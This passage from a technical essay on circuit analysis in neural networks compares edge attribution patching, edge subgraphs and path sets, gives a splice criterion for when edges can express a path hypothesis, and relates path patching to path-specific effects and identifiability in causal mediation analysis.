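Such errors can be large in real models. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores correlated only weakly with the measured effects of patching (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Even so, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges EAP had selected worked better than EAP alone.

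EAP also fails when the gradient is zero. This always happens if L is the KL divergence from the full model's output, because that divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been replaced. The variant by Hanna and colleagues, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(c + (k/m)(r − c)), for k = 1 to m

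For a language model, r and c in this formula stand for the token embeddings of the two texts. With m = 5, the value the researchers used, the average gradient in the small network is 8.4 and the score is 16.8, much closer to 16. With more steps, the score would approach 18 instead of 16, because blending the inputs changes everything f₁ receives, not just this edge.

Hanna and colleagues compared these methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored each circuit on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on the counterfactual inputs. When the model had to name a country given its capital, EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every circuit size. On the name-completion task, both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actually patching each edge quickly passed 0.8.

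Methods also differ in how they choose which edges to keep. Syed and colleagues keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. Another approach starts at the logits and repeatedly adds a high-scoring edge whose receiver is already in the circuit, so every edge leads to the output. Bhaskar and colleagues instead train a mask for each edge, a number between 0 and 1 that mixes the edge's two possible values, and round the masks at the end.

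### What an edge score measures

Cutting one edge makes every path through it unimportant, so the edge's score describes those paths as a group. The change in z_u combines everything that reaches the sender u from the input, and the gradient adds up every path from the receiver v to the output.

For example, cutting x → f₀ in the two-function network raises the output from 12 to 30. Replacing the input only on x → f₀ → Y raises it by 2, and doing so only on x → f₀ → f₁ → Y raises it by 16. The edge's effect of 18 doesn't show how much each path contributes. If the two path effects had been 16 and −16, the edge's effect would have been zero even though both paths mattered.

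Wu and Barez point out that the effects of separate edges don't add up either. Cutting x → f₁ alone raises the output by 7 and cutting f₀ → f₁ alone raises it by 16, but cutting both raises it by 27, not 23. They think this is one reason why EAP-IG does worse on single prompts. With 1,000 edges of GPT-2 small, a circuit chosen for one name-completion prompt recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one chosen for the whole dataset recovered about 65%.

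High scores on two consecutive edges therefore do not show that the path through both carries an effect. Suppose A and B each pass on the input x, and M outputs the pair of values it receives. C multiplies the number from A by 10, D multiplies the number from B by 10, and the output is the sum of the two products. With r = 1 and c = 2, the output is normally 20.

| What receives the counterfactual value | Change in output |
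|---|---|
| edge A → M | 10 |
| edge B → M | 10 |
| edge M → C | 10 |
| edge M → D | 10 |
| path x → A → M → C → Y | 10 |
| path x → B → M → D → Y | 10 |
| path x → A → M → D → Y | 0 |
| path x → B → M → C → Y | 0 |

All four edges score 10, and EAP would compute these scores exactly because the network is linear. Yet A's signal never reaches D. The edge A → M gets its score because C uses A's signal, and M → D gets its score because of B's signal.

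*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses this kind of problem as a failure of transitivity. C may not depend on A even if B depends on A and C depends on B. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would have survived without the boulder too.

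The hiker's case differs from the one in the table, where the path from A to D carries no effect. The path from the boulder through the ducking to survival does carry an effect, since a hiker who ignored the boulder would die. The boulder's overall effect on survival is zero because it also creates the danger that the ducking averts.

Mueller cites two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and B must lie on every causal path from A to C. M lies on every path from A to D, but A determines only half of what M outputs, so the first condition fails. Mueller expects both conditions to fail for most heads and neurons, because many other things influence each component and many paths bypass it.

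His warning mainly concerns graphs whose edges represent the influence of one component on the next. He makes an exception for graphs in which every edge represents influence on the model's output, as the scores here do. A high score on A → M shows that A matters to the output, but the table shows that A need not matter to every component further along the circuit.

Scoring edges only by their effect on the output can also miss the path that leads into a feature. An earlier study of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but the circuit contained nothing that fed into that feature. When Mueller repeated the analysis with the feature's own activation as the target, he found a chain leading to it. Features for particular numbers feed into features for number sequences, which feed into features for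 increasing sequences.

### Circuits defined by edges and by components

The recent paper *Query Circuits* specifies a circuit by its edge set alone. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), calls a set of edges faithful if patching or ablating all the other edges preserves the output. By the equivalence above, only patching with all values taken from one counterfactual run always matches a path set. The survey also covers circuits whose nodes are learned features instead of heads and MLP layers. The same reasoning applies to them if the features form a computational graph and the replacement values come from a single run.

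*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) instead defines a circuit as a set of nodes and all the edges between them in the full graph. This keeps every path that passes only through selected nodes. In the two-function network, selecting both f₀ and f₁ keeps all four paths, so a set of nodes cannot represent the hypothesis that both layers matter but f₁ does not use f₀'s output.

They also test circuits differently, by setting the selected components to zero and measuring how much accuracy the model loses. This shows whether the model needs those components, not whether they are sufficient. The circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP blocks chosen with EAP-IG. Across six tasks and five models, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks consisted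 largely of the same MLP blocks.

Edges may distinguish tasks whose circuits share many components. In the comparison by Hanna and colleagues, the circuit for naming a word's category and the one for naming a capital's country shared 58% of the components that appeared in either, but a much smaller share of their edges. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit scored 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains part of that difference.

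## When do a path set and an edge subgraph say different things?

Every edge subgraph determines a set of paths, so a researcher can always restate a circuit of edges as paths. The reverse often fails. When two important paths pass through the same component, an edge subgraph that keeps both also keeps two spliced paths, each made of the first part of one path and the last part of the other. A path set can be restated as edges exactly when it already contains every spliced path that its members generate. Otherwise, the enclosing subgraph, which is the smallest edge subgraph that contains all the edges of the path set, includes paths that are not in the set.

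### Two paths that meet at one component

A path set and an edge subgraph can differ even in a network with only three components, f₀, f₁ and f₂. Each component reads the sum of the input x and all earlier components' outputs, and the network's output Y is the sum of x and all three components' outputs. The direct-edge graph of this network has ten edges and eight paths from x to Y, one for each subset of components that a path can pass through.

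Suppose a researcher claims that only two of the eight paths matter:

- x → f₀ → f₁ → Y
- x → f₁ → f₂ → Y

The two claimed paths, x → f₀ → f₁ → Y and x → f₁ → f₂ → Y, both pass through f₁. Following the first path to f₁ and then the second gives x → f₀ → f₁ → f₂ → Y. Following the second to f₁ and then the first gives x → f₁ → Y. The claimed paths use six edges (x → f₀, x → f₁, f₀ → f₁, f₁ → f₂, f₁ → Y and f₂ → Y), and any subgraph that contains these edges also contains the two spliced paths.

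Suppose the reference input is 1, the counterfactual input is 0, and every component outputs the sum of its inputs. In an ordinary run on the reference input, f₀ outputs 1, f₁ outputs 2 and f₂ outputs 4, so Y is 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8. The network only adds, so each of the eight paths contributes 1. Testing the path set, which has two paths, therefore gives 2, and testing the enclosing subgraph, which contains four, gives 4.

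The two tests differ at f₁. In the path test, Y reads a copy of f₁ that receives 1 from f₀ and 0 from x, while f₂ reads another copy that receives 0 from f₀ and 1 from x. Both copies output 1. In the subgraph test, a single f₁ receives 1 from each source and sends the sum, 2, to both Y and f₂.

For this pair of inputs, the path set explains 25% of the total effect and the enclosing subgraph explains 50%. If the researcher tested the edges of the two paths instead of the paths themselves, the score would double, and the whole increase would come from paths outside the original claim.

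Someone else might propose that the important paths are x → f₁ → Y and x → f₀ → f₁ → f₂ → Y. This set shares no paths with the first one, but its enclosing subgraph has the same six edges.

Researchers do convert paths to edges. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, searched for complete paths in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. To compare their method with others on a public benchmark, they needed a score for each edge, so they gave each edge the sum of the scores of the paths that contained it. If each path in the example has a score of 1, the same six edges each score 1 under both rival claims, so the benchmark would rate the claims identically.

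*How To Do Patching Fast* describes the same structure in a transformer, in an example its author credits to Sam Marks. One path runs through head 0.0, an MLP layer and head 1.0, and the other runs through head 0.1, the same MLP layer and head 1.1. To keep only these two paths, the tester has to run the MLP layer on two different inputs and send each result to a different head. Edge patching can't do that, because all the kept edges out of a component carry the same value.

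According to the post, edge patching can implement any path hypothesis in which all copies of a component have the same input. That condition is stricter than necessary. For example, a subgraph that cuts only f₁ → Y gives the counterfactual input to the copy of f₁ that feeds Y and the reference input to the copy that feeds f₂. Copies need the same input only if the rest of their route to the output is important.

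### Why the criterion holds

Suppose an edge subgraph keeps exactly the paths in a set P, and two of those paths pass through the same component v. A path that follows one of them to v and then the other from v onward uses only edges from these two paths. The subgraph keeps all those edges, so it also keeps the spliced path, which must therefore be in P.

For the other direction, suppose P contains every spliced path that its members generate. We need to show that the enclosing subgraph keeps only paths in P. Let x → v₁ → v₂ → … → Y be any path it keeps. Each edge of this path belongs to some member of P, though different edges may belong to different members.

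1. Some member of P contains the edge x → v₁. Since no edge leads into x, this member begins with x → v₁.
2. Some member contains the edge v₁ → v₂. Follow the member from step 1 as far as v₁, and this one from v₁ on. The resulting path begins with x → v₁ → v₂, and it is in P because P contains all spliced paths.
3. Repeat this for each further edge. Every round gives a member of P that agrees with the chosen path for one more edge. Once the chosen path reaches Y, the two are identical, so the chosen path is in P.

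If the enclosing subgraph adds paths that are not in P, then every other subgraph that keeps all of P adds them too, because it must contain every edge of the paths in P.

You can check the criterion by hand by listing, for each component, the ways in which members of P arrive and the ways in which they continue to the output. P must contain every combination. In the example, paths arrive at f₁ from x or from f₀ and continue to Y directly or through f₂, which makes four combinations, and the claim includes two of them. If all the paths through a shared component arrive the same way or all continue the same way, splicing them there produces no new paths.

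The number of added paths can grow quickly. Two paths that meet at one component generate at most four paths, including the original two. If they meet at three components and take different routes in between, they generate 16, because a path can switch from one to the other at each meeting point. Some of the 16 appear only when a spliced path is spliced again.

The added paths may make no difference in a particular network. In the earlier example, where component M passes on a pair of numbers, keeping only A–M–C and B–M–D gives the same output as keeping their enclosing subgraph, because the two spliced paths, A–M–D and B–M–C, have no effect.

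Any two different path sets, however, give different results for some choice of functions. If f₀ multiplies its input by 10, f₁ by 100 and f₂ by 10,000, again with inputs 1 and 0, each path contributes a different power of ten, so the digits of the output show which paths the test kept. The full network gives 11,111,111, the two claimed paths give 1,001,000, and their enclosing subgraph gives 11,001,100. Replacing the two paths with their enclosing subgraph therefore changes the claim, even if a test on one network doesn't reveal the change.

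Some definitions of a path's effect include the added paths. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines the effect along selected paths using an edge subgraph that contains them. If that subgraph consists of the six edges and the functions are identities, this definition gives an effect of 4 rather than 2 along the two claimed paths.

### Added paths and interactions are separate problems

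So far, all the functions have been linear. Nonlinear components add a complication that is easy to confuse with splicing. Let f₀ and f₂ still output their inputs, but let f₁(u) = max(0, u − 1), which is 0 unless u exceeds 1.

In an ordinary run on the reference input, f₁ receives 2 and outputs 1, f₂ receives 3 and outputs 3, and Y is 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. In the path test, each copy of f₁ receives only 1, because one of its two sources carries the counterfactual value, so both copies and the network output 0. In the subgraph test, f₁ receives 2 and sends 1 to both Y and f₂. f₂ then sends 1 to Y, so Y is 2.

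| Test | All functions identity | f₁(u) = max(0, u − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 8 | 6 |
| Path set | 2 | 0 |
| Enclosing subgraph | 4 | 2 |

The last two rows differ by 2 in both columns, but for different reasons. With identity functions, each added path contributes 1 whether or not the other paths carry the reference input. With the threshold in f₁, none of the four paths through f₁ has an effect by itself. The subgraph gives 2 only because f₁ receives the signals from x and f₀ at the same time, and together they exceed its threshold.

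An interaction of this kind can also occur when splicing adds no paths. The set containing x → f₁ → Y and x → f₀ → f₁ → Y satisfies the criterion, since both paths leave f₁ by the same edge. Its enclosing subgraph has four edges and contains only these two paths. With the threshold in f₁, the path test and the subgraph test both give 1, although either path alone gives 0. Whether edges can express a claim depends only on the graph and the path set, while the component functions determine whether the effects of the paths add up.

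A researcher can measure the effect of a single path by giving the reference input to that path alone, or by giving the counterfactual input to that path alone. In a linear network the results agree, but here they differ:

| Path or paths | Output when only these receive the reference input | Fall in output when only these receive the counterfactual input |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four paths that avoid f₁ | 1 | 1 |
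| Each of the four paths through f₁ | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the eight separate effects | 4 | 8 |
| All eight paths together | 6 | 6 |

The first method misses f₁'s contribution, because one signal alone can't activate it. The second counts the contribution twice, because f₁ stops responding if it loses either signal. Brunello and colleagues use the second method. Starting at the input, they compute how removing one signal changes the output of the next component on the path, pass that change to the component after it, and continue to the logits. This isolates a single path correctly, but the scores can't be added up as shares of the model's behaviour.

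Edge scores have the same limitation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* gives this as a reason to model relations between edges, and starts with two edges that each change the input of the same component.

### How many path sets can edges express?

With two components, the direct-edge graph has four paths and so 16 possible path sets, including the empty one. An edge subgraph can represent each of them. Every path through f₀ reaches it directly from x, and every path through f₁ goes directly from there to Y, so splicing two paths at a shared component never produces a new path.

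With three components there are eight paths and 256 path sets. Only f₁ has more than one way in and more than one way out. Four paths pass through it, and of the 16 ways to select from those four, ten satisfy the criterion:

- none of the four paths
- any one path (four ways)
- the two paths that arrive the same way or the two that leave the same way (four ways)
- all four paths

The six exceptions are the four selections of three paths and the two rival claims from the example. The other four paths avoid f₁, and a researcher can include or exclude each of them freely, which gives 16 combinations. Edge subgraphs can therefore express 10 × 16 = 160 of the 256 path sets.

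These numbers depend on how we draw the network as a graph. If the two-component network has a node S for the sum x + f₀(x), all four paths pass through S. They arrive from x or from f₀, and they continue to Y directly or through f₁. This is the same pattern as at f₁ above, so edge subgraphs can express only 10 of the 16 path sets. One of the six they can't express is the hypothesis that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use to introduce path patching, that only the path through both f₀ and f₁ is unimportant.

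The table extends the count to four components. Its last column counts circuits made of the input, the output, whole components, and all the edges between them.

| Components | Path sets | Expressible as edges, direct-edge graph | Expressible as edges, sums drawn as nodes | Expressible as whole components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 160 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,904 | 82 | 16 |

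When sums are nodes, every path either passes through or skips the component at each layer. An edge subgraph can keep the route through the component, the route around it, or both at each layer. Edge subgraphs can therefore represent 3ⁿ non-empty path sets for n components, plus the empty set.

Redrawing the graph with direct edges, which Wu and Barez call the residual rewrite, therefore makes edges much more expressive, but the share of path sets that edges can express still falls from 100% to 62.5% and then to about 6%. With four components, the graph has 15 edges for its 16 paths, and many edge subgraphs contain the same paths because some of their edges are not on any complete route.

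The counts weight all path sets equally, although nobody would propose most of them as explanations. They measure how many distinctions a researcher loses by switching from paths to edges, but not how often a real circuit depends on one.

### Removing a circuit

Researchers also test circuits by removing them and observing how much of the behaviour remains. Paths and edges differ more here than in the tests that keep a circuit. With identity functions and an ordinary output of 8, the removals give:

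| What the tester removes | Paths that still carry the reference input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The two claimed paths | 6 | 6 |
| The four paths of the enclosing subgraph | 4 | 4 |
| The six edges of the enclosing subgraph | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the six edges also removes paths that lie mostly outside the circuit. For example, x → f₀ → Y uses the edge x → f₀, and x → f₂ → Y uses f₂ → Y. Of the eight paths, only x → Y uses none of the six edges.

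In this linear network, keeping the two claimed paths gives 2 and removing them leaves 6, which add up to the full 8. Keeping the edge subgraph gives 4 and cutting its edges leaves 1, which add up to only 5. The missing 3 comes from x → f₀ → Y, x → f₂ → Y and x → f₀ → f₂ → Y, which mix edges from inside and outside the subgraph and so lose the reference input in both tests. A large drop after cutting a circuit's edges therefore doesn't show that the circuit's own paths produced what was lost.

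The tester can remove fewer unclaimed paths by cutting only f₀ → f₁ and f₁ → f₂. This removes both claimed paths and one other, x → f₀ → f₁ → f₂ → Y, and leaves 5. No set of cuts removes only the two claimed paths. They share no edge, so the tester has to cut at least one edge from each, and every such pair of cuts also removes another path.

*How To Do Patching Fast* describes a way to avoid part of this problem by swapping the roles of the two inputs. The tester runs the network on the counterfactual input and patches stored reference values into every edge outside the subgraph. Then only paths that lie entirely inside the subgraph carry the counterfactual input. In the example, f₀ and f₁ output 0, f₂ receives 1 from x, 1 from f₀ and 0 from f₁, and Y is 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 4. This is the result of removing only the four paths of the enclosing subgraph.

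The exchange works whenever the unimportant paths (the ones to be removed) satisfy the splice criterion, even if the important paths don't. With three components, this raises the number of path sets that edge patching can test from 160 to 224. The remaining 32 are those in which the important paths through f₁ match one of the two rival claims from the example. In these sets, neither the important nor the unimportant paths satisfy the criterion, so testing them requires at least two versions of f₁.

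### Copying a component

A set of edges can express the claim if we draw those two versions as separate nodes. We replace f₁ with f₁ᵃ and f₁ᵇ, which compute the same function from the same inputs, but f₁ᵃ sends its output only to Y and f₁ᵇ only to f₂. This doesn't change the result of an ordinary run. The graph grows from ten edges to twelve because each copy needs its own edges from x and f₀.

The two claimed paths are now x → f₀ → f₁ᵃ → Y and x → f₁ᵇ → f₂ → Y. They no longer meet between the input and the output, so they generate no spliced paths. The subgraph made of their six edges contains exactly these two paths, and testing it gives 2 with identity functions and 0 with the threshold, as the path test does. This one copy makes all 256 path sets expressible as edges, since f₁ was the only component that could produce spliced paths.

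Copying the input and every shared component produces the treeified graph, where edges can express any path set. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, describe a related technique for causal graphs. When an intervention gives a variable several values at once, they split its node into one copy per value.

Whether edges can express a hypothesis therefore depends on the graph, and so does the size of a circuit. Six edges out of ten and six out of twelve are different claims about the same network, so edge counts are comparable only when the researchers used the same graph. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* mentions one alternative to the standard graph, whose nodes are terms in the model's forward pass.

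Splitting a component's output into parts sometimes achieves the same thing as copying the component. In the pair-of-numbers example, M can become two nodes, M₁ for the number from A and M₂ for the number from B. The paths A–M₁–C and B–M₂–D then share no node, so edges can express them. This only works because C uses only the first number and D only the second. Splitting M this way therefore requires knowing something about how its output is organised. Copying f₁ didn't require such knowledge, but we also learned nothing from it about how f₁ works.

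### Can edges express the induction hypothesis?

The first revision of the induction hypothesis by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which they call All-Positional, offers a published case to check. In their song example, where the model has to predict "bad" after the second "I missed you so", All-Positional includes these routes through the first-layer heads at "bad":

- from the preceding token "so", through any first-layer head, to the induction head's key;
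- from the token "bad" itself, through any first-layer head, to the induction head's value.

Whether edges can express this depends on how the nodes are defined. The usual graph for automated circuit search ignores token positions, so it can't distinguish information about "so" from information about "bad". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, makes one decision per edge for all token positions and leaves position-aware search to future work.

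Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give each head a separate node at every position, with separate edges carrying queries, keys and values between positions. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, they ranked edges with and without letting scores of opposite sign cancel across positions. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data disagreed on 3.9%. When the model had to continue a date range with a later year, position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

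Edges between heads apparently can't express All-Positional, even in a graph with positions. Each first-layer head at "bad" has one output, from which the induction heads compute both the key and the value. The claimed paths enter this head from "so" and from "bad" and continue to the key and to the value, but the hypothesis includes only two of the four combinations, as at f₁. Giving the key and the value separate edges doesn't help, because the head's output already mixes the signals from "so" and "bad".

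The enclosing subgraph therefore adds a path from "so" to the value and a path from "bad" to the key. With eight first-layer heads and two induction heads, this adds 32 paths at the position of "bad" alone. The published scores are for path sets, so they don't show how much the added paths would change the 48.6% that All-Positional explains.

Head 1.5 needs the added paths from "bad" to the key for parroting. If the researchers had stated All-Positional as a set of edges, it would already have included some of the paths they added in their last revision, and the test could not have shown what the model does without them.

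The initial hypothesis doesn't have this problem. It sends the token "bad" directly to the value and uses the previous-token head only for the key, so no first-layer head serves both. Edges can express this hypothesis if positions and the induction heads' inputs are separate nodes. The later revisions all allow first-layer heads to serve both the key and the value, but with different tokens for each, so they fail the criterion too. In the final version, the key of head 1.5 can depend on "bad" as well as the preceding tokens, but its value still can't depend on the preceding tokens.

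Copying heads solves the problem here as well. For All-Positional, each first-layer head at "bad" needs one copy for the key and one for the value. The final version needs a third copy because the keys of heads 1.5 and 1.6 now depend on different tokens. The original experiments used a different hybrid text for each input of the induction heads, which amounts to running separate copies of the first layer.

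Splitting the first-layer heads' outputs by source token would be a more informative solution. An attention head outputs a weighted sum with one term for each token it attends to, so the terms for "so" and "bad" could become separate nodes, the first connected to the key and the second to the value. This would be exact only if the attention weights stayed fixed. In the real model, replacing "bad" changes the head's query at that position, which changes the weight on "so". Both terms therefore still depend on both tokens.

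## How does causal mediation analysis treat effects along chosen paths?

Statisticians and epidemiologists studied how much of an effect travels along a particular path long before anyone patched a transformer. Their field, causal mediation analysis, uses the same kind of graph, but the nodes are variables such as a drug dose or a patient's survival, and the functions connecting them are unknown. The field's central quantity is the same as the path-patched output. The field also has a theorem about paths and edges, which is easy to mistake for a result about what an edge subgraph can express.

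### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a treatment A affects an outcome Y both directly and through a mediator M. Let M(a) be the value M takes under treatment a, and let Y(a, m) be the outcome when we set A to a and M to m. The total effect of changing the treatment from a′ to a is Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)).

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin. One patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and the drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. We assume that aspirin alone does nothing, and we code taking the drug, taking aspirin and recovering each as 1. The patient recovers with the drug and not without it, so the total effect is 1.

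To separate the two routes, we need the nested quantity Y(a, M(a′)), the outcome under treatment a when the mediator takes the value it would have had under a′. In this example, Y(1, M(0)) describes a patient who gets the drug but takes no aspirin, because they would have taken none without the drug. The patient doesn't recover, so the natural direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), is 0. For a controlled direct effect, the researcher instead fixes aspirin at a chosen level. If everyone takes aspirin, this effect is 1.

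Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding M constant blocks the route through M, but no variable lies on the direct edge, so we can't block that edge by holding something constant. Nested quantities avoid this problem, and researchers have used them in two ways:

- Pearl withholds the drug but gives the patient the aspirin they would have taken with it. The effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 0.
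- Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, give the drug and take away the aspirin it would have prompted. The effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 1.

Both call the result the natural indirect effect. The two versions correspond to the two ways of measuring a single path in the previous section, and they again differ because the drug and the aspirin interact. Only the second version, added to the natural direct effect, always gives the total effect.

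### Path-specific effects and path patching

Pearl extended mediation analysis from direct and indirect effects to chosen paths in larger graphs. In the version that Avin and colleagues restate, the researcher chooses an edge subgraph, and every edge outside it carries the value its source node would have under the baseline treatment. The path-specific effect is the outcome under the new treatment in this modified model, minus the baseline outcome.

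If the new treatment is the reference input r and the baseline is the counterfactual input c, the modified outcome is the output of the edge-subgraph test. For example, in the graph with A, M and Y, keeping only the path A → Y gives Y(r, M(c)). The terms can be confusing because Pearl's "reference value" is the baseline, which corresponds to the counterfactual input in path patching.

The two fields also compare the output after a cut with different baselines. In the two-function network with r = 1 and c = 2, the output is 12 on r, 42 on c, and 28 when f₀ → f₁ is cut. The path-specific effect is the change from the output on c, 28 − 42 = −14, and it measures the effect of the kept paths. Path patching compares 28 with the output on r, and the difference of 16 is the part that the kept paths do not account for.

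Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen give a definition that works for every path set, including those that edge subgraphs can't express. To find Y, they compute each variable that Y reads from separately, using only the paths that reach Y through that variable. They then remove the last edge from those paths and repeat the process for that variable. A shared variable can therefore take a different value for each route from it to Y, as its copies do in the treeified graph. If the important paths carry r and all others carry c, the result is the path-patched output.

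### The recanting witness

The fields differ in how they find these numbers. A patient can't both take a drug and not take it, so mediation researchers ask whether a quantity is identifiable, meaning that a given kind of data determines it even though the functions are unknown.

Take the chain W → A → M → Y with an extra edge A → Y, where W is now the treatment. Suppose we want its effect along W → A → M → Y alone, when it changes from w′ to w. We then need

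Y(A(w′), M(A(w))),

where Y's first argument is the value that arrives directly from A. A has to respond to the treatment when it influences M and ignore the treatment when it influences Y directly. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it changes its story. They prove that an effect with a recanting witness is not identifiable, even from the results of every possible experiment.

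The proof uses two made-up populations. All variables are 0 or 1, and each population has three equally common types of person, who differ in how A responds to the treatment. M copies A, and Y is 1 if A, M or a fair coin flip is 1.

| Type of person | Population 1: A untreated, A treated | Population 2: A untreated, A treated |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

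In both populations, A is 1 for two thirds of untreated people and one third of treated people. Every other experiment also gives the same results in both. The path-specific effect, however, depends on how A's values with and without treatment combine in the same person. In population 1, everyone has a 1 in one condition or the other, so Y is always 1. In population 2, the third type has a 0 in both conditions and their Y depends on the coin, so Y is 1 with probability 5/6 across the population. Without treatment, the probability that Y is 1 is 5/6 in both populations. The effect along the path is therefore 1/6 in population 1 and zero in population 2.

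A small change in the question can determine whether it has an answer, as a medical example from Avin and colleagues shows. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. In their graph, AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers affect survival directly, but headaches do not. Suppose we ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it needs the value it would have with AZT for its direct effect on survival and the value it would have without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

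### Node, edge and path interventions

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen place questions about effects along chosen paths in a hierarchy of three kinds of intervention. A node intervention sets a variable to the same value for every variable it directly affects. An edge intervention can set a different value for each outgoing edge, and a path intervention can set a different value for each outgoing path.

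| Intervention | Example | Response of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A is a | Y(a, M(a)) |
| Edge | A is a′ for A → Y and a for A → M | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Path | W is w′ for W → A → Y and w for W → A → M → Y | Y(A(w′), M(A(w))) |

A node intervention is an edge intervention that assigns the same value to every edge leaving the node. An edge intervention is a path intervention that assigns the same value to all paths starting with the same edge.

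What researchers can learn from data about node and edge interventions depends on how much they assume. The single-world model assumes only that variables respond independently of one another under one set of interventions, which a randomised trial could in principle check. This assumption is enough to identify the effects of node interventions, but not those of edge interventions that use conflicting values, such as Y(a, M(a′)), because nobody can observe a person's outcome under a together with the same person's mediator under a′.

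The multiple-worlds model, which Pearl uses, also assumes independence between different variables' responses under conflicting treatments. If Y(a, m) is independent of M(a′), two separate experiments are enough. With a randomised treatment and no hidden common causes, the result is the mediation formula:

P(Y(a, M(a′)) = y) = Σ P(y | a, m) · P(m | a′), summed over all values m.

This assumption is controversial because no experiment can test it. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that it could fail if the people whose mediator responds strongly to the treatment are also those whose outcome is unusually sensitive or insensitive to the mediator.

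Even the stronger model doesn't solve the recanting witness problem. It makes *different* variables independent but doesn't constrain how one variable's responses to two treatments are related, and the two populations in the table differ in that relationship.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen generalize this in a theorem about interventions that assign a value to every path from the treatment to the outcome, as path patching does. Such an intervention is edge consistent if all paths with the same first edge have the same value. When researchers observe all the variables, a path intervention is identifiable under the multiple-worlds model if and only if it is edge consistent. In the table's last row, both paths begin with W → A but have different values, so the intervention is not edge consistent. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) tries to choose the HIV treatment with the best chemical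 effect while holding patients' adherence at a reference level. It uses edge interventions because they are always identifiable in this model.

Linear models are an exception, since all path interventions are identifiable when every function is linear and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Changing W then shifts A by the same amount for everyone, so a person's value of A under one treatment determines their value under the other. In each population in the table, the treatment instead changes A by different amounts for different people.

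### Identification is no obstacle in a network

Researchers know all the functions in a neural network and can run them on any input. They can compute both A(r) and A(c) for the same pair of texts, which is like learning which type each person in the table is. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen allow for something similar in digital circuits, where they say one might be able to combine a logic gate's responses to conflicting inputs.

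A recanting witness therefore doesn't prevent a path-patching test. The introductory hypothesis of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, that only x → f₀ → f₁ → Y is unimportant, contains a recanting witness. In the numerical version, f₀ sends 4 to f₁ and 2 to the output, and both values come from ordinary runs. The researcher doesn't need to assume independence, because the output for each pair of inputs can be calculated exactly. Averages over the dataset still depend on which pairs the researcher samples.

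### Two meanings of "edge"

Edge consistency depends only on the first edge of each path, whereas the splice criterion applies at every component where paths meet. The edge-inconsistent path sets are therefore not the same as the path sets that edge subgraphs can't express.

In the chain, keeping W → A → M → Y and cutting A → Y gives an ordinary edge subgraph. It contains a single complete path, so it satisfies the splice criterion, and a tester can run it by patching one edge. As a path intervention on W, however, it is edge inconsistent, because W → A → M → Y and W → A → Y share their first edge but are assigned different values.

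In the hierarchy, an edge intervention assigns a fixed value that the researcher chooses, whereas a patched edge carries whatever its sender outputs on the counterfactual input. In a network, the tester can look up A's output on that input, A(c), and assign it to the edge A → Y as a fixed value. In a population, A(w′) varies from person to person, and nobody can observe it in someone who received w.

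Edge consistency is the stricter condition. If a path's importance depends only on its first edge, a spliced path is important too, because it has the same first edge as an important path. In the three-component network from the previous section, four edges leave the input, so only 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 path sets are edge consistent, compared with the 160 that edge subgraphs can express. This agrees with Avin and colleagues' result that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one that blocks only edges leaving the treatment.

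### A mechanism or only a calculation?

Being able to compute an output doesn't settle what we can learn about the model from it. In an ordinary run, every recipient that reads a component's output receives the same value. Mediation researchers have long argued about the corresponding question for people.

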